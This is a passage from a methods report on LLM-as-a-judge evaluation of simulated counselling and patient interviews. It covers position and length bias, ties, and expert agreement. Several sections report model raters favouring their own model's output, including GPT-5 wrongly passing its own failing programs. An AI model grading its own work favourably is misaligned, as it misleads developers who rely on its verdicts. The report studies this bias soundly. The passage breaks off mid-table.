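Without a tie option, a rater that sees no difference must still name a winner, and position may decide which one. Allowing ties didn't reliably make the verdicts in Zarei and colleagues' study more consistent. Complete reversals became less common in seven of eight settings, but total disagreement between the two orders rose in six. The raters often preferred one summary in one order and called a tie in the other. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, disagreement rose from 27% to 39%.

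DeepSeek-V3.1 returned a tie for only one of 1,200 pairs in the same layout, but its disagreement rate rose from 53% to 70%. Just mentioning ties in the instructions changed how it chose between the summaries.

The tie option worked better when the raters first wrote a separate review of each summary and then compared the two on one criterion at a time. They used the same reviews in both orders, so the order couldn't affect the reviews. Combining reviews with a tie option reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging by criterion without either. But the raters called a tie in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons and consistently picked a winner in only 9% to 29%. With the reviews but no tie option, they consistently picked a winner in 37% to 73%. A rater that always answered "tie" would be perfectly consistent but wouldn't help anyone choose between interviewers, so reports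 of consistency should also include how often the same interviewer won in both orders.

Ties are worth allowing when someone will act on individual verdicts or use them to train a model, because a forced choice between two equal interviews would be misleading. They matter less when a developer only wants an average over many clients and balances the order of the interviews, because arbitrary choices then mostly cancel out. The rater's settings also affect the tie rate. On identical pairs, GPT-OSS-120b returned a tie in 12.7% of verdicts with low reasoning effort and 2.3% with high effort.

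### Using probabilities instead of a single verdict

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it chooses one. If these probabilities are available, a developer can record that the rater gave A 55% and B 45%, rather than only that A won.

The probabilities can also settle some verdicts that change with the order. Suppose the rater gives A a 90% chance of winning when A's transcript comes first and 40% when it comes second. If only the likelier verdict is kept from each reading, A and B win once each, which the swap-and-tie rule counts as a tie. Averaging the probabilities instead gives A 65%, because the rater preferred A more strongly in the first reading than it preferred B in the second.

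Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested judge models on pairs of replies with known human preferences. With ties allowed and counted as half correct, averaging the judgements from both orders before choosing a verdict raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 56.7% to 73.1%. GPT-4o, which was much less affected by order, improved only from 88.1% to 88.4%. Keeping the average as a fraction was better calibrated than converting it to a win, which treats 65% for A the same as 95%.

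Asking the rater for an explanation before its verdict can make the probabilities less informative, because the explanation has usually committed it to one side. On one benchmark, the average spread of GPT-4o's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. The average effect of order was about the same either way, but extreme reversals were less common without an explanation.

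ESC-Judge and PsychePass both used raters that reason at length before answering. Such a rater may give its verdict a probability close to 1 in one run and reach the opposite verdict in the next, so repeating the comparison is probably a better way to measure its uncertainty than using the final probabilities.

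## Length, style and a model rater's preference for its own output

Judging each pair in both orders doesn't correct a rater's preference for long replies or its own style of writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues at Stanford measured both preferences in interviews with simulated patients.

### Eight interviewers that rank one another

Ansari and colleagues took 200 cases from published teaching material for standardized patients. Each case has notes for the student who conducts the interview and private instructions for the actor. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, received the student's notes and interviewed every patient. Mistral Small 3.1 played all the patients, so the patient was never from the same family as the interviewer. This produced 1,600 conversations, in which the interviewer and patient each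 spoke four times.

The eight models then rated the conversations. For each patient, each rater read all eight conversations in random order, without the models' names. It scored each conversation from 0 to 5 on five criteria and ranked them from best to worst, with no ties. The raters did the same with the conversations cut off after two, four and six turns, which made 6,400 rankings in all.

The five criteria were accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. None of them covers empathy or open questions, and four replies are too few to show much interviewing skill. The rankings are therefore weak evidence of that skill, though still good evidence of how the raters judge their own output.

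### Answer Rank Bias

*Self-preference* is a model rater's tendency to rank its own model's output higher than other raters rank that same output. Ansari and colleagues measure it with *Answer Rank Bias*. If there are *J* raters and *r*ₖⱼ is the place that rater *k* gives to model *j*'s interview, the bias of model *j* is

*D*ⱼ = [1 / (*J* − 1)] × Σ *r*ₖⱼ − *r*ⱼⱼ

where the sum runs over every rater except *j*. The first term is the average place from the other raters, and the second is the place from the model's own rater. First place counts as 1, so a positive result means that the model ranked its own interview higher than the others did. Ansari and colleagues also subtract an estimate of the effect of presentation order.

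In an invented example, models A, B, C and D each interview the bus driver and then rank all four interviews.

| | A's interview | B's interview | C's interview | D's interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place from rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Place from rater B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Place from rater C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Place from rater D | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Answer Rank Bias | 0 | +0.33 | +1.33 | +1.00 |
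| Own-answer win rate | 100% | 67% | 67% | 33% |

The *own-answer win rate* is the share of competing interviews that a rater ranks below its own, so it depends on the quality of the rater's interview as well as on its bias. A looks the most biased by this measure, but all the raters agree that its interview was the best. D looks the least biased, even though it is the only rater that doesn't rank D's interview last. Answer Rank Bias corrects for quality by comparing different raters' opinions of the same interview.

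A's score of 0 on this measure doesn't show that A is impartial, because A can't place its own interview higher than first.

### Self-preference in interviews

The table gives the results for the full conversations. The average places follow from the published win rates and biases.

| Model | Place from its own rater | Average place from the others | Answer Rank Bias | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
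| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.6 | 3.8 | +1.20 | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.9 | 4.8 | +0.90 | 58.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.2 | 5.0 | +0.80 | 54.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.0 | 5.7 | +0.65 | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | +0.47 | 88.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.3 | +0.41 | 29.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | +0.37 | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.1 | 6.2 | +0.11 | 27.5% |

Opus ranked its own interview above 88.4% of its competitors, and Qwen3.5-122B ranked its own above only 29.9%. The other raters' rankings correspond to win rates of about 82% for Opus and 24% for Qwen, so each model placed itself only six or seven percentage points higher than the other raters did. Their self-assigned win rates differ so much mainly because the other raters also ranked Opus far higher.

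A model's own-answer win rate also varies with the quality of its answers. Qwen3.5-122B ranked first of the eight models when the raters saw only two turns and last when they saw all eight turns. Its own-answer win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, while its Answer Rank Bias fell only from 0.62 to 0.41.

Averaged over the eight models, the bias was 0.57 places at two turns, 0.53 at four, 0.62 at six and 0.61 at eight. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.17), so there is no clear trend with conversation length. The estimate was positive for all 32 combinations of model and length, though three were too small to distinguish from zero.

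In a ranking of eight transcripts, moving up one place means beating one more of the seven others, so moving up 0.61 places raises the pairwise win rate by 0.61 / 7, or about 9 percentage points. If outside raters split evenly between two interviewers, a rater that shares a model with one of them would choose it about 59% of the time. This is a rough estimate because the raters ranked eight transcripts together instead of comparing two. But 9 points is far more than the half-point gap between second and third place on the PsychePass leaderboard.

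Any one model's rater could be right about its own interview and the other seven wrong, but this can't be true of all eight models. The eight places average 4.5 whatever the true order is, and the raters gave their own interviews an average of about 4.0, so they overrated themselves by at least half a place on average. Identifying which ones did so requires comparing the rankings with clinicians' judgements. Ansari and colleagues described their blinded physician review as incomplete in September 2026 and do not appear to have published its results by early December.

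### Self-preference in single answers

Ansari and colleagues also had the eight models answer 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Self-preference averaged 1.22 places, or 17 percentage points, twice as much as in the interviews. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers between first and second on average, while the other raters ranked them between fourth and fifth. Opus's self-preference was 0.97 places, close to the maximum possible because the other raters ranked its answers second on average.

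The difference between answers and interviews has no established explanation. It may arise because the patient takes half the turns in an interview, so less of the text is the interviewer's own writing.

Two further checks used only the single answers. When the raters ranked 100 sets of answers without any criteria, self-preference was 1.26 places, so the criteria weren't causing it. When the raters saw the name of the model behind every answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Hiding the names therefore does little to prevent self-preference, and the raters must be responding to something in the writing itself.

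Exactly what raters respond to in their own output is less clear. Ansari and colleagues cite evidence that raters favour text they find predictable, as a model's own text tends to be. But Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that self-preference was only weakly linked to predictability. It was more closely linked to a rater's ability to recognise its own output and to the length of that output.

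### When a preference for one's own work is deserved

A strong model may prefer its own output because that output is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) notes that this is hard to rule out in conversation, which has no answer key, and uses tasks with checkable answers instead. Pombal and colleagues did the same with programming problems, looking only at tests that a program had failed and counting how often each rater wrongly said it had passed. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this error for its own programs as for those of unrelated models.

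Good programmers may make subtler mistakes, which any rater would miss. Pombal and colleagues therefore sorted the programs by how hard they were to judge. The ratio for GPT-5 was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, though it disappeared in the easiest one. Some published estimates of self-preference are probably too high. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found that correcting a flaw in the usual method could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

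Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than when raters scored each reply separately, perhaps because a rater can more easily recognise its own reply next to another. They also found that, in medical conversations, self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referral than on criteria about accuracy. Empathy, the most common dimension in comparisons of counsellors, is closer to communication than to accuracy.

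Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, found a similar pattern with 12 raters and 2,205 pairs of chatbot replies that people had also judged. In nine of twelve pairings of a rater with a related model, the rater favoured that model's replies by 5 to 11 percentage points. The effect was largest for overall quality and naturalness and smallest for safety. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own replies by 10 points but marked down those of GPT-4, an older model from the same family, by 7.

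Human raters can also favour answers from their own group. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians and five models rated answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. The odds of a higher rating were 1.66 times as great when Gemini 2.5 Pro rated answers from its own model family, 1.23 times as great when GPT-5 did so, and 2.65 times as great when clinicians rated other clinicians' answers. This isn't necessarily prejudice, because the clinicians' answers may have suited local practice better, but we can't assume that expert raters are neutral when one of the interviewers is human.

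### Longer replies and better places

In the Stanford interviews, length was associated with much larger differences than self-preference was. At eight turns, interviews in which the interviewer's replies were twice as long ranked about 2.7 places higher, equivalent to 39 percentage points of pairwise win rate. This estimate compares interviews with the same patient, judged by the same rater, and controls for the interviewer model. The difference was 1.7 to 3.0 places in the shorter versions and 1.3 places for single answers.

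Choosing how much to say is part of an interviewer's skill, whereas a longer answer to a physician's question may well be a better one. Suppose the bus driver says, "I did stop once, for a year." One interviewer asks, "What was that year like?" Another congratulates her, explains that most smokers need several attempts, describes two kinds of nicotine replacement and ends with three questions. The second reply is more complete and easier to verify, but the first is more likely to get her to talk about her father's death. The psychiatrist at the addiction clinic in India was far briefer than the models, so a rater that rewards length could penalize the way clinicians actually talk.

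But the correlation alone doesn't prove that the raters are biased. A longer reply may include something valuable, such as advice on when to seek urgent help, and the criteria explicitly included completeness. A patient who happens to reveal more also gives the interviewer more to respond to. The figure for doubling may be an extrapolation, because the same model's replies to the same kind of patient seldom differ that much in length.

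Experiments that change only the length are more informative. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared replies with padded versions that were no better, and with shorter versions that were incomplete. Three of its five raters preferred the padded versions, while Claude slightly preferred the originals. All the raters usually recognised the incomplete replies, so a rater can prefer padding and still judge completeness well.

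*The Unreliable Judges* compares 71 human experts with six models, which also showed self-preference. When the researchers attached answers to the wrong questions, the models kept giving high scores to long answers but not to short ones. Directly altering a model rater's internal activity showed that wordiness was a major cause of the bias.

Other tests have found almost no effect of length. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the effect stayed below 0.011 for every rater when they all used the same pairwise instructions. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* reports only weak correlations between length and score, though it didn't vary length separately from content. Padding the therapist's turns in TherapyGym didn't raise the scores either. Length bias seems to depend on the rater and its instructions, so developers have to test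 for it in their own comparison. An easy way is to add empty phrases to some of the transcripts and judge them again.

### Whether people also prefer length

If people choose the longer reply equally often, a model rater that does so may only be agreeing with them. Three studies measured both.

In *MTalk-Bench*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) had people and models compare spoken conversations of several turns. People chose the longer response 56.5% of the time and the shorter one 43.5%, a gap of 12.9 points, allowing for rounding. Among the model raters, the gap was 14.2 points for GPT-4o Realtime, 17.3 for Qwen-Omni-Turbo and 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Du and colleagues conclude that model raters have a stronger length bias than people, but this is too broad, because Gemini's preference was weaker than people's and the other two models' margins of error overlap with the human one.

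PRIMEAPE offers a cleaner comparison because the people and the models judged the same pairs. People chose the longer reply in 60.2% of pairs, and the models in 64.9%. For overall quality, people and models hardly differed when the lengths were within 25% of each other. When one reply was at least twice as long as the other, the models chose it 9.1 points more often than people did. A comparison between a terse clinician and a talkative model would fall into the second group.

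Williams and colleagues measured how much the odds of a higher rating rose with each standard unit of length. The increase was no larger for GPT-5 than for the clinicians, but it was far larger for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Study | Measure | People | Model raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Lead of the longer response, in percentage points | 12.9 | 4.1 to 17.3 |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Share of pairs in which the longer reply won | 60.2% | 64.9% on average |
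| Williams and colleagues | Odds ratio per standard unit of length | 1.20 | 1.11 to 3.38 |

Most of the raters that Williams and colleagues tested were also too lenient towards irrelevant content, although they noticed missing information reasonably well. Such a rater would mark an interviewer down for leaving something out but not for lecturing the client about irrelevant matters.

The figures from human raters are an imperfect standard, because someone reading at leisure may admire a long reply that a client might not like having to sit through.

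### Raters from other families

The obvious remedy for self-preference is a rater unrelated to any of the interviewers. This is difficult when the interviewers include the best models from every major company, because the strongest available raters are then all among the models being compared. A developer can still choose the rater separately for each pair, for example by having Gemini judge GPT against Claude.

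Ansari and colleagues cite a review in which OpenAI's models were the most common raters in medical benchmarks. In their own study, they found the strongest self-preference in the two OpenAI raters. They recommend using raters from several model families and reporting each rater's results separately.

A rater and a model from different companies can still be related, because developers often train small models on text from larger ones. Pombal and colleagues cite a finding that raters also favour models trained on data the raters generated, so a specialised counselling model trained on GPT's conversations may have an advantage with a GPT rater.

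### What a panel can and can't fix

A panel of raters from different model families reduces self-preference because its members favour different interviewers. Suppose an OpenAI model and a Google model are equally good, and the panel has one rater from each of four companies, including OpenAI and Google. If the OpenAI and Google raters each add 9 points to their own company's model, the two biases cancel out. If the second interviewer instead comes from a university with no rater on the panel, the OpenAI model keeps an average advantage of 9 / 4, or about 2 points. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of raters from five families also reduced self-preference without removing it.

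Combining raters doesn't remove a bias they all share. If each of the four adds 9 points to the interviewer with the longer replies, so does the panel. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust each rater's Elo ratings towards the consensus of all the raters. Before the adjustment, the ratings that models gave themselves were between 21% below and 56% above the average from the others. Afterwards they were between 15% below and 4% above, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the consensus will still favour wordy replies if most of the raters do.

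Raters turn out to share a great deal. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their decisions with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two raters' errors was 0.39. By the formula that discounts repeated verdicts on the same client, nine raters with this correlation are worth

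9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single rater was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best rater beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Even when all nine raters agreed, they were wrong in about 9% of cases.

The best models share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of replies. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent raters. Errors were about as strongly correlated between raters from different companies as among three Gemini models. Adding weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones raised its equivalent number of independent raters from 1.9 to 3.8. Even so, the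 mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

PRIMEAPE reports the same result for preferences, which are closer to the judgement of an interview. A vote of the five best raters did no better than the best one alone. In 8.9% of cases, all five agreed with each other but not with the human annotator, and in most of these they picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie. Agreement among model raters is therefore a poor substitute for a check by clinicians. A panel is still worth using when related models are competing, because it handles self-preference better than it handles other biases.

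### Controlling for length

Researchers can control length before or after the judging. Zarei and colleagues did it beforehand with news summaries. Without this control, the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs. They then had a program count the words and send each summary back for rewriting until it was close to a tenth of the article's length. The average gap between winner and loser shrank from about 13 words to one, and the longer summary won 57%. Instructions alone would not have been enough, since one model's first drafts met the target only 7% of the time.

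A fixed length would be a mistake in an interview because it would force the interviewer to pad good short questions. The comparison should partly measure how well the interviewer decides when to be brief. An upper limit, such as the 100 words PsychePass asked the general models to keep to, stops lectures and still allows short replies. The developer should check that the models stay within it.

Adjusting the verdicts afterwards leaves the interviews alone. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a *length-controlled win rate*, which removes the contribution of length from a statistical model of the preferences. This brought one benchmark's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena. In the terms of the Bradley–Terry model, a simple version is

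ln [P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = ln π_A − ln π_B + β × (length of A's replies − length of B's replies)

The program estimates β from all the verdicts. It then predicts who would have won if the lengths had been equal.

Adjusting for length works only if length varies within each interviewer's sessions. If A always writes 60 words and B always writes 20, the verdicts can't show whether A wins because its replies are better or because they are longer, and the adjusted result depends entirely on the assumptions built into the formula. The adjustment can also remove credit for real skill, since keeping replies short at the right moments may be part of what makes an interviewer good.

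### Reference verdicts and a common style

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures self-preference as the win rate a rater gives its own replies minus the win rate they get under a *reference verdict*, the combined judgement of three models that aren't competing. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, gave its own replies a win rate of 52.3% against a Llama model. The reference gave them 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated itself, even though it rated its replies higher than Llama did (50.0%).

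The reference agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs. That is enough to detect a large bias, such as the 42 points by which the smallest Qwen model overrated itself, but hardly enough to settle a close comparison. A reference made of models also has any preferences those models share. For interviews, clinicians' verdicts on a sample of transcript pairs would be a better reference, if the clinicians agree with one another.

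Chen and colleagues also had another model rewrite both competitors' replies in the same style. This lowered one small Llama model's self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 points, which supports the idea that raters respond to familiar writing. Rewriting would suit factual answers better than interviews, because it would erase the counsellor's phrasing of a reflection, which is much of what the rater is supposed to judge.

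### When client, interviewer and rater are related

A comparison with simulated clients uses models as client, interviewer and rater, so models from the same family can distort it in more ways. In ESC-Judge, the client, the rater and one of the interviewers were OpenAI models, while the competing interviewers were Llama models. In PsychePass, a DeepSeek model judged a group of models that included another DeepSeek model. Neither design can show how much the related interviewer gained from the connection.

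Using related models as rater and interviewer leads to the self-preference described above. If the client and interviewer are related, the conversation itself could change, because the simulated client might respond more openly to phrasing that resembles its own. Even a fair rater would then see a better interview. When all three models are related, the whole transcript may read like the rater's own writing.

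DIPSY hints at such an effect, because GPT-5.4 lost its lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash when a Google model replaced the OpenAI patient and acted as judge. This is only one reversal, and the two patients may have differed in many other ways. The Stanford design avoids the problem by using a patient model from a fourth company, but it therefore can't measure the problem's size.

A developer can measure both effects by varying the client and the rater separately. In this invented example, interviewer A is an OpenAI model, B is a Google model, and the figures are A's win rates.

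| | OpenAI rater | Google rater |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI client | 66% | 50% |
| Google client | 58% | 42% |

Changing the rater shifts the result by 16 points, and changing the client shifts it by 8. A developer who had used OpenAI models throughout would have found A clearly better, while one who had used Google models would have chosen B. The average across the four combinations of rater and client is 54%. Testing for self-preference requires only more judging, because a second rater can read the existing interviews, but adding a second client means conducting every interview again.

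## How far clinicians agree with one another

Developers usually check a model rater against clinicians. If two clinicians often choose different winners from the same transcripts, no model rater can agree closely with both, and it is unclear which clinician's choices it should match.

### What an expert comparison requires

Researchers use the word "expert" for quite different people. The 15 experts in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) were counselling professionals in Japan who knew motivational interviewing. Eleven had at least ten years' experience, and the panel included psychologists, doctors, nurses, career counsellors and a pharmacist. The eight reviewers in *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (Sinha, Guttal and colleagues, 2026) included three psychology students, two industry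 practitioners and a professor who works on AI for mental health.

Kiuchi and colleagues called their three counsellor systems Moon, Star and Sun, and shuffled the order for each client, to hide which model conducted which interview. But Star was the same system every time, and five of the experts read its sessions with all six clients, so they could have learned what to expect from it. New labels for each client would prevent this.

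Each expert also needs to read every interviewer's session with a given client, as the experts did in this study. If one expert reads interviewer A's sessions and a stricter one reads B's, A may rank higher for that reason alone.

Kiuchi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which coders trained for 39–40 hours on the MITI and still reached only fair agreement on some scales. Training can also make experts less representative of practitioners in general, because they have learned to apply the same rule. Kiuchi and colleagues gave no joint training and instead averaged many separate opinions.

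Experts usually judge only a sample of transcripts because long ones take so much time to read. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, capped conversations at 20 turns or 4,000 words to standardise the time clinicians needed. At 250 words a minute, 4,000 words take 16 minutes to read, so a pair takes 32. ESC-Judge has 375 pairs, and one expert would need 200 hours to read that many at this length.

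The material can also be distressing. Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Roleplaying with Structure*, had their experts complete the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire before comparing replies. Anyone who scored 5 or more had to stop until they felt better.

### Fifteen experts and eighteen sessions

Kiuchi and colleagues tested how far experts agree when rating Japanese-language counselling sessions about problems at work. One counsellor was GPT-4-turbo with a one-line instruction to be supportive and encouraging. The other two were GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both given a structured procedure that required two reflections before each question and led from the problem to a first step. Claude 3 Opus also played the six clients, whose profiles gave only their sex and approximate age. These models are long outdated, but the study's findings about raters are still useful.

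The experts scored each session from 1 to 5 on overall quality and on scales adapted from the four MITI global scores. Each transcript had eight to ten raters.

*Single-rater reliability* is the intraclass correlation for individual experts' scores. Let *S* be the variation between sessions, *R* the variation due to some experts being stricter than others, and *E* everything else, including chance. Then

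single-rater reliability = *S* / (*S* + *R* + *E*)

*Averaged reliability* is the same measure for the mean of *k* experts' scores:

averaged reliability = *S* / (*S* + (*R* + *E*) / *k*)

Averaging leaves the differences between sessions intact and shrinks the rest.

| Scale | One expert | Average of 15 experts | Average of 9 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
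| Softening sustain talk | 0.03 | 0.30 | about 0.2 |
| Partnership | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Overall quality | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The published reliabilities are for the average of 15 experts, which makes them too high for this study because no transcript had that many raters. The last column applies the same formula to nine experts, the median number per transcript. One expert's score is a poor measure of a session, but the average of nine is fairly dependable on four of the five scales. When single-rater reliability is 0.20, it takes 16 experts to reach 0.80. On softening sustain talk, it would take about 130.

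These figures probably understate how well experts would agree when comparing two sessions, because they count differences in strictness between experts as disagreement. If *S* is 20, *R* is 30 and *E* is 50, single-rater reliability is 20 / 100, or 0.20. An expert who compares two sessions is equally strict with both, so *R* drops out of the calculation and reliability rises to 20 / 70, or 0.29.

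The panel did detect a large difference between the two GPT-4-turbo counsellors. When the same expert scored both with the same client, the structured one averaged 0.80 points higher on overall quality (95% interval 0.44 to 1.16). The experts found no significant difference between the two systems that used the structured procedure, but with only six clients they could have missed a modest one.

The near-zero reliability for softening sustain talk probably stems more from the clients than from the experts. The experts rated the clients' naturalness 4.65 out of 10 on average and described them as compliant, formal and repetitive. In one session, the client accepts the counsellor's advice after its third reply, and the remaining seven exchanges are thanks and encouragement. An expert can't tell how well a counsellor handles reluctance if the client shows none. When sessions hardly differ on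 a skill, *S* is close to zero, and even excellent raters will have low reliability. More reluctant simulated clients might therefore improve both the agreement between experts and the test of the interviewers.

### Consistent scores that differ from the experts'

Four model raters each scored the same transcripts three times. In the table, reliability is for a single run, averaged over the five scales. Distance is the average gap between a model's score and the expert panel's, in points on a five-point scale.

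| Rater | Reliability of one run | Distance from the experts | Overall quality, one-line GPT-4-turbo | Overall quality, structured GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 4.44 | 3.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.81 | 1.04 | 4.61 | 4.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 4.03 | 3.97 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.72 | 1.21 | 4.72 | 4.92 |
| Expert panel | – | – | 2.39 | 3.22 |

Claude Opus 4.8 was closest to the experts, although Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were more consistent. Gemini's scores for cultivating change talk barely changed between runs, with a reliability of 0.94, but it gave the structured GPT-4-turbo sessions 4.75, while the experts gave them 3.42. A model that scores consistently across repeated runs may still be applying a different standard from the experts.

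The model's reliability of 0.8 comes from comparing its own repeated scores, whereas the experts' 0.2 comes from comparing different people's scores, so the gap doesn't show that the model is a better rater. An expert who scored the same transcript twice might also be quite consistent.

The experts clearly preferred the structured GPT-4-turbo counsellor, but three of the four models gave the one-line version a higher overall score, Opus by only 0.06. Gemini ranked the two in the same order as the experts, even though its scores were the furthest from theirs. How close a rater's scores are to the experts' is therefore a poor guide to whether it will prefer the same counsellor.

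The wording of the overall scale may explain part of this. The scale covered the counsellor's acceptance, openness and belief in the client's strengths, and a counsellor who keeps encouraging the client can seem to have all three. The models' written reasons often cited a respectful tone and quick planning as strengths, while the experts complained about directiveness and shallow reflection of feelings. On partnership, empathy and cultivating change talk, all four models agreed with the experts that the structured version was better. This is a good reason to collect a separate verdict on each dimension.

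### Training and a clearer rubric in VERA-MH

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), developed at the US company Spring Health, tests whether chatbots respond safely to simulated users who may be suicidal. Raters judge whether the chatbot detects the risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and stays within the proper limits of an AI.

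*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 15 licensed clinicians rated early versions of the conversations, with at least three clinicians rating each one. Two clinicians rating the same conversation gave different ratings 57% of the time. They agreed 48% of the time on whether the chatbot detected risk, but only 36% of the time on whether it took appropriate action.

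Chance alone could explain most of the matches. The clinicians chose "best practice" in 46% of their ratings and "actively damaging" in 7%. Random matching would produce agreement of 33% to 44%, depending on how the other 47% were divided between the remaining two options. The actual agreement was 43%, so kappa was at most 0.15. Belli and colleagues blamed the low agreement on limited training and a rubric that didn't clearly separate the options.

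For the 2026 validation, the team revised the rubric into a form with 30 specific items. Six clinicians with 8 to 21 years' experience trained on it, and three of them independently rated each of 90 conversations. After every 30 conversations, the team checked agreement and gave the clinicians general feedback.

| | Pilot | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 15 | 6 |
| Preparation | Limited training | Training, calibration and regular feedback |
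| Pairs of ratings that differed | 57% | 17% |
| Agreement corrected for chance | 0.15 at most | 0.77 |

Bentley and colleagues say that the three trained clinicians disagreed 25% of the time, counting every case in which at least one differed from the others. The pilot instead counted disagreements between pairs of clinicians. By that measure, the trained clinicians disagreed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons, or 17%.

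The improvement is very large, but it can't be credited to training alone, because the rubric, form, conversations and panel also changed. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians' shared habits may have raised agreement. In the cognitive therapy trial that Roth and colleagues described, reliability fell by half when an outsider joined a practised team, so VERA-MH needs to be tested with clinicians from outside Spring Health.

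VERA-MH also measures something narrower than interviewing skill. Some of its items concern whether the chatbot did a particular thing, such as giving the user a valid 24-hour crisis line. Clinicians who disagree about this can look for the line in the transcript, but that kind of check can't settle a disagreement about how well an interviewer understood the client.

Even on this narrower question, the most common disagreement, in 63 of the 229 cases, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The worst item determines the rating for a whole dimension, so disagreement about one item can move the rating from one end of the scale to the other. For example, one clinician may think that a vague remark about being tired of everything called for a direct question about suicide, while another sees no risk in it.

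### When experts choose between replies

Sinha and colleagues asked eight reviewers which reply a therapist should give at each turn of a conversation. For every turn, each of three open models wrote one reply that validated the client's feelings, one that asked Socratic questions to examine the client's thinking, and one that offered another way to see the situation. The model then chose which to send. The reviewers read one ten-turn transcript from each model without knowing which technique it had used. At each turn, they could keep the model's choice, prefer one of the alternatives, or reject all three.

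The reviewers' kappas were 0.02, 0.10 and 0.12 for the three models, so they agreed barely more than chance would predict. They agreed somewhat more on the techniques a reply used. When they rated how strongly it used Socratic questioning, Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, ranged from 0.10 to 0.43. For validation it was only −0.01 to 0.20, although they were usually confident that validation was present. Reviewers can evidently recognise a Socratic question but disagree about whether it was asked at the right time.

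This evidence is too weak to support Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that judging what is therapeutically appropriate is inherently subjective. The panel mixed psychologists with people from technical fields, there were only three transcripts, and the alternative replies came from the same model at the same point in the conversation. If those replies were about equally good, even careful clinicians would have had little reason to choose the same one.

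The experts in Vu and colleagues' study agreed more when they scored whole sessions than when they compared pairs of replies to single client messages. Two psychotherapists rated 35 simulated sessions on specific skills, such as paraphrasing and validating emotions, and reached an intraclass correlation of 0.45. Vu and colleagues say they used a majority vote because their experts came from different schools of therapy.

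Experts can agree closely when they compare counsellors. The two counsellors who checked PsychePass reached kappas of 0.85 or more with each other. They compared whole sessions on one dimension at a time, which may be easier than choosing the best next reply.

### Error and schools of therapy

Suppose the bus driver says that a cigarette is the only break she gets. Interviewer A replies, "It's the one part of the day that belongs to you." Interviewer B replies, "Could you take tomorrow's break without a cigarette and write down how you feel?" A counsellor trained in motivational interviewing might prefer A, because B sets a task before the client has decided to change. A cognitive therapist might prefer B, because it lets the client test a belief that keeps her smoking. They disagree about how fast to go and who should set the direction, but neither is mistaken. A rater does make a mistake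 if she prefers B because she missed the client's earlier refusal to do any homework.

Researchers can distinguish these kinds of disagreement by asking experts to judge some pairs twice, several weeks apart, and by comparing agreement within and between schools. This table shows invented match rates for two panels.

| Who is compared | Panel with much error | Panel divided by school |
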